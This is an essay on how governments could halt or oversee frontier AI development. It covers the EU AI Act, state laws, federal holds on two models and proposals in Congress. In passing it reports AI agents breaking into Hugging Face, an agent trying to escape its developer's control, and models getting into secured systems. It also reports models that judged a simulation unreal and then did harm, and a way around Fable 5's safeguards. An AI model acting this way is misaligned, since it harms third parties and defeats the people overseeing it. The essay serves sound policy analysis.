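Advocates also point out that companies can withdraw their promises, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) therefore wants the government to set mandatory standards that developers can't rewrite. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who questioned Huang at a hearing that December, said Congress "has an obligation to pass laws to protect our nation".

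A law can also bind competitors that have promised nothing. In the game with two companies, pausing became the better choice once continuing carried an extra one-point penalty. A fine could impose that penalty on both companies at once, without an agreement between them that might break antitrust law. But an American law has little power over a developer in China, and a rule achieves little when hardly anyone checks compliance, as with New York City's hiring law.

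### What the existing laws compel

The EU's AI Act goes furthest. It requires the developer of a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk to test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

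California's SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, and must send the state summaries of any catastrophic risks it sees in its internal use of models. If it breaks its framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A promise to halt unsafe work is therefore enforceable if it is in the framework, but the developer can remove it, provided it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

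New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers less time to report incidents. The legislature's original version would also have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version doesn't include that ban.

Illinois's SB 315 adds safety audits. According to Crowell & Moring, California has started to regulate the auditors through a group of laws signed in October 2026 that create a process for validating them. SB 813 is part of this effort.

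| Law | Disclosure | Incident reports | Outside audit | Power to order a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (systemic risk) | Mostly to regulators | Without undue delay | Not routinely, but the Commission can evaluate a model | The Commission, for models on the EU market |
| California's SB 53 | Public framework and model reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No | None |
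| New York's RAISE Act | Public framework | 72 hours | No | None |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Public framework | Yes | Yes | None |
| California's SB 813 | Not its main subject | Not its main subject | Validates auditors | None |

None of these laws expressly lets an official stop a training run. The Commission can take a model off the European market, while the states mostly rely on fines. A state attorney general can ask a court for remedies beyond fines under general consumer law, as Florida's has done, but nobody knows yet whether that will work.

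The duty to report incidents also has gaps. In California, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around safeguards, the deception counts only if it materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Nobody was physically hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI may not have had to report it.

### How Washington held back two models

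The federal government has no comparable AI statute, but it has interfered with releases more than any state has. In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking officials to design a voluntary system for giving the government early access to powerful models. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), says the order does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered. Developers could let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Officials had until 1 August to work out the details.

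On 12 June, before the system existed, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *US Govt Orders Anthropic To Suspend Foreign Access To Fable 5* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick informed the company. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the company switched both models off for every customer to make sure it complied.

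This was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic says the government's letter gave no details. The company believed officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic saw, the model found only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. This is the company's account, and the government may have known more than it disclosed. Commerce later lifted the controls, and customers began to regain access on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

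In late June, the White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. The Tech Portal's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout delayed amid US national security review* (2026) reports that the request came from the national cyber director's office and the science policy office, and that the first release was expected to reach only about 20 business customers. Altman told his staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer" (Gold (2026), in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*). According to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*, he said publicly that he didn't mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

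OpenAI's agreement to the request was formally voluntary, but a company that has just seen the government shut off a rival's best model may not feel free to refuse. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* reasonably calls the reviews under the June order "nominally voluntary."

The government had lifted both restrictions by the end of July, after informal negotiations. In September, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from British testers while it made sure American systems were secure (Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026)). Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, so such a hold could reduce outside scrutiny.

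Two well-documented cases show that the government can already delay a release, so a statute would restrain officials as well as companies. The cases don't quite establish the claim in ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration is "regularly" preventing releases without specifying its criteria. Brad Carson, who heads a political group that supports AI safety rules, told CNN that the handling of Fable was "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". He and Anthropic think the government should have some power over unsafe models, but they want it to follow published rules.

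### What Congress could choose from

The proposals differ in who could order a halt, what that person could stop, and how bad things would have to be.

| Proposal | Who could order a halt | What they could stop | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Development, internal use or release | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Release or use | Near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage |
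| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Running AI systems | Certain catastrophic incidents |
| ARI's blueprint | Senior officials for 72 hours, then a court | Development, internal use or release | Present or imminent severe harm |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Congress, through the statute itself | Advanced development, and release of superintelligence | From the start |

The FRONTIER Act's emergency order would give the Secretary of Commerce explicit power to stop training, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

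The Act, as Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in July 2026, would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a new version in which the federal rules would be a minimum and stricter state laws would still apply, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

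Anthropic's draft would limit government power much more. To suspend a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model could soon, and foreseeably, cause over $1 billion of damage or kill or badly injure more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control, according to the law firm Baker Botts. No other federal agency could suspend the model. The firm says the power covers a model's release or use but not its training.

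Baker Botts adds that no incident the leading developers have disclosed has caused harm on that scale. The thresholds can still be useful because they concern what might happen, but a judge would have to predict a disaster larger than any on record, possibly while the developer's own experts argued that it wouldn't happen.

Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain the technical ability to shut their systems down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, but only once a system was causing certain catastrophic incidents, and that could be too late.

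Sanders and Casar's pause would last until a federal agency existed to protect the public from AI. Their bill's definition of superintelligence could be too broad or too narrow. Crowell & Moring lists several of the criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research and to get into secured systems without authorisation. Models at Anthropic and OpenAI did both in 2026. If one criterion is enough, the bill would ban existing systems that few people would call superintelligent. If a model has to meet every criterion, including continuing to operate when a human tries to shut it down, a developer could probably argue that its model falls just short.

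A licensing law would require developers to get official approval before going ahead, whereas an emergency power lets them carry on unless an official intervenes. Licensing therefore protects the public better when officials know little, but any delay in the licensing office also delays the industry. Amodei's proposed aviation-style agency, which could block a model that failed outside tests, is somewhere in between. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill that would punish employees who deploy "unauthorized systems", which suggests some kind of permit.

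Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans. They would need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto from Trump, who has resisted anything that might hinder the industry. A modest bill on incident reports looks much more likely to pass than a ban.

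### Stop first, or ask a judge first?

Under ARI's plan, an emergency order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If it did, the order would stay in force while the court considered the case, up to a fixed limit. Anthropic's customers waited 19 days for Fable 5 to start coming back. Under ARI's procedure, the government would have had to take its evidence to a judge by the third day.

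A mistaken halt is costly, but the risk of one may be worth taking. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on computing. An order that left all of it idle for 72 hours would waste about $82 million, roughly a twelfth of the $1 billion disaster in Anthropic's draft. The order would be worth that waste if it had more than a 1 in 12 chance of preventing the disaster. This calculation leaves out the harm to customers who would lose a service they depended on, so it supports halting first more strongly for a training run than for a popular product.

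Neither procedure would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because officials have to know what to halt. For more than a week after the break-in, OpenAI itself didn't know that its agents were responsible, so no official could have ordered it to stop them.

This is why ARI's proposals for inspection may matter more than its emergency power. Government examiners would follow each covered developer continuously, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. In 2014 it assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight biggest. Developers would report how far AI was automating their research, both quarterly and within four business days of a major change. An examiner at OpenAI in late May 2026 might have heard about the agents that reached the internet and asked why the tests were continuing.

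ARI would also require each safety framework to specify when the developer must stop. If people disputed whether a safeguard was good enough, further development or deployment would halt until they resolved the dispute.

### A regulator modelled on the stockbrokers' own

Some people want the industry to write many of its own rules under government supervision. Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that makes and enforces binding rules for American stockbrokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can overrule it. According to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), Demis Hassabis called for a similar standards body for AI in July 2026, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had reportedly helped to develop another version. Google had published its own plan in June.

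In Thomas's design, developers could not deploy a model, even internally, until it had passed safety evaluations. The body would examine companies and impose lighter penalties, such as extra testing. A government agency would approve the body's rules and handle serious violations, with powers that include suspending a model after its release. A levy on computing providers would fund the system.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, doubts that AI self-regulation backed by the government would stay private. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman, William Douglas, said the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door" and hoped never to use it. But self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control over the rules and punishments. A self-regulatory body for AI would decide which companies could sell products worth billions of dollars, so it would face even more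 pressure for federal control.

A private body might also be unable to act quickly on its own. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded at an early stage that FINRA probably couldn't expel a member through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case. If courts treated private AI regulators the same way, one that found a dangerous model would have to wait for a government agency to confirm the halt, and would lose much of its speed advantage when speed matters most.

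Cato would instead create several small private bodies, each under an existing agency. The federal cybersecurity agency might oversee one for cyber risks, and the health department one for biological risks. A separate federal centre for AI standards would handle the remaining questions. This would put expertise in the right places, but it has the same weakness as regulation by sector. OpenAI's agent that tried to escape in May was working on a spreadsheet, and it isn't clear which body would have overseen it.

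### Whom would the regulator serve?

Regulatory capture happens when companies come to steer the regulator that is supposed to control them. Close supervision makes this easier. Examiners who spend years with the same company may adopt its way of thinking or hope for a job there, and the public can't see much of their work because it involves trade secrets.

The proposals include some sensible protections. ARI would rotate examiners, restrict their moves into jobs at the companies they examine, and limit how much of an auditor's income could come from one developer. Developers would pay auditors' fees into a fund run by the regulator, so an auditor wouldn't depend on keeping its client happy. Thomas would give independent members of his body's board a majority of two or three seats, but would require a majority of the industry's members to approve each new one. That would keep out people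 who know nothing about AI, but it would also let companies veto anyone they expected to be tough.

Politicians can capture a regulator too. Thomas notes that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so a new AI agency could become lenient or vindictive after an election. He wants a private board partly because the president couldn't dismiss its members. But Cato's objection also applies here, since courts probably won't let people outside the government's control have much power over companies. So Congress can't both fully protect the regulator from politics and let it shut down a laboratory. Clear criteria and quick access to a court would at least make misuse easier to challenge.

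### Could officials understand the models?

Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns about $1 million a year, more than Congress lets civil servants earn. This is a serious obstacle, but mostly a financial one. A hundred such engineers would cost $100 million a year. If the five or so largest developers split that equally, each would pay $20 million, or about 0.6 percent of the minimum AI spending for the FRONTIER Act's top tier. ARI suggests using the national laboratories' special hiring and pay rules, and expects the number of examiners to be a bigger problem than their competence.

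If Anthropic's account of the Fable order is accurate, the government recalled a model over a trick that also worked on competitors' models. This supports the view that officials don't understand AI. But they acted even though they had no established system for judging a model. Without an expert regulator, officials who lack expertise may still regulate AI, improvising as they go.

### Rules that age and models that recognise tests

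A statute passed in 2027 could easily be out of date by 2029. ARI's plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year for that long, it would increase about 260,000-fold. Compute probably can't grow that much, but nobody could write detailed technical rules today for even a small part of that growth. The law would have to set the goals and let a regulator set and revise the tests and thresholds.

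ARI would have the regulator review its standards on a fixed cycle and never lower the margin of safety. That would prevent the sort of backsliding seen in companies' own frameworks, but it could also preserve mistakes, because officials would have to prove that a useless requirement added no safety before they could drop it. Thomas would let the government set a deadline for the industry body to write a new rule, and write the rule for it if the body missed the deadline. Companies would then have a reason to keep the rules current.

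Another problem with tests is that a model may behave differently when it recognises one. When Anthropic simulated one of its break-ins, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 wrote that they believed the situation wasn't real, and then did harm. A model could also behave well because it recognised the test, so a regulator that licensed models on test results alone might certify one that would be dangerous in ordinary work.

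This weakness is a reason for regulators to look at more than tests, but not a reason to prefer self-regulation, because company tests share it. Examiners could read records of what models did when employees used them for real work, check that monitors were running, and interview staff. A model might recognise a staged test, but it would have more trouble telling which days of ordinary work would be inspected. ARI proposes inspecting companies' practices as well as testing their models.

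### Would China pull ahead?

How much regulation would slow American developers in the race with China depends on the rule. OpenAI says its new monitoring requires about 20 percent more computing. If a law added that much to all American training, developers would need about seven weeks to make up the difference, with compute growing fourfold a year, and the delay wouldn't grow each year. This is a rough estimate, but it suggests that monitoring and inspection wouldn't decide the race. An open-ended pause like the one Sanders and Casar propose might decide it, unless China paused too.

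American law could still restrict Chinese models inside the United States. Thomas proposes prohibiting cloud companies from offering a foreign model unless its American version meets the rules, and keeping a register of approved open models. Hadfield proposes penalising businesses that buy unregistered models, so the government could halt a model's deployment by suspending its registration. Neither measure would stop a determined individual from downloading a model or affect what a laboratory in Beijing trained for its own use.

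The Trump administration has already accepted some of this trade-off. It often talks about beating China, yet it delayed two of the most advanced American models within a month because it considered their cyber capabilities dangerous.

### Fifty rulebooks

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, says conflicting state laws will hold AI back. Its chief economist counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, and states enacted 131 of them. He estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster AI adoption would raise tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast points out that this figure depends on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, while only three states have passed laws requiring frontier developers to have safety frameworks.

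Those three laws mostly differ in ways a large company can handle. If California allows 15 days to report an incident and New York allows 72 hours, a developer can satisfy both by reporting within 72 hours. State laws would conflict if one state required something that another prohibited, or if states demanded separate audits of the same model.

Federal law could remove the duplication while still letting states set stricter rules. Under ARI's plan, a developer that met a federal duty would automatically satisfy any state duty that covered the same conduct and was no stricter. The industry would prefer a single national standard, but Congress has so far been unwilling to override state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
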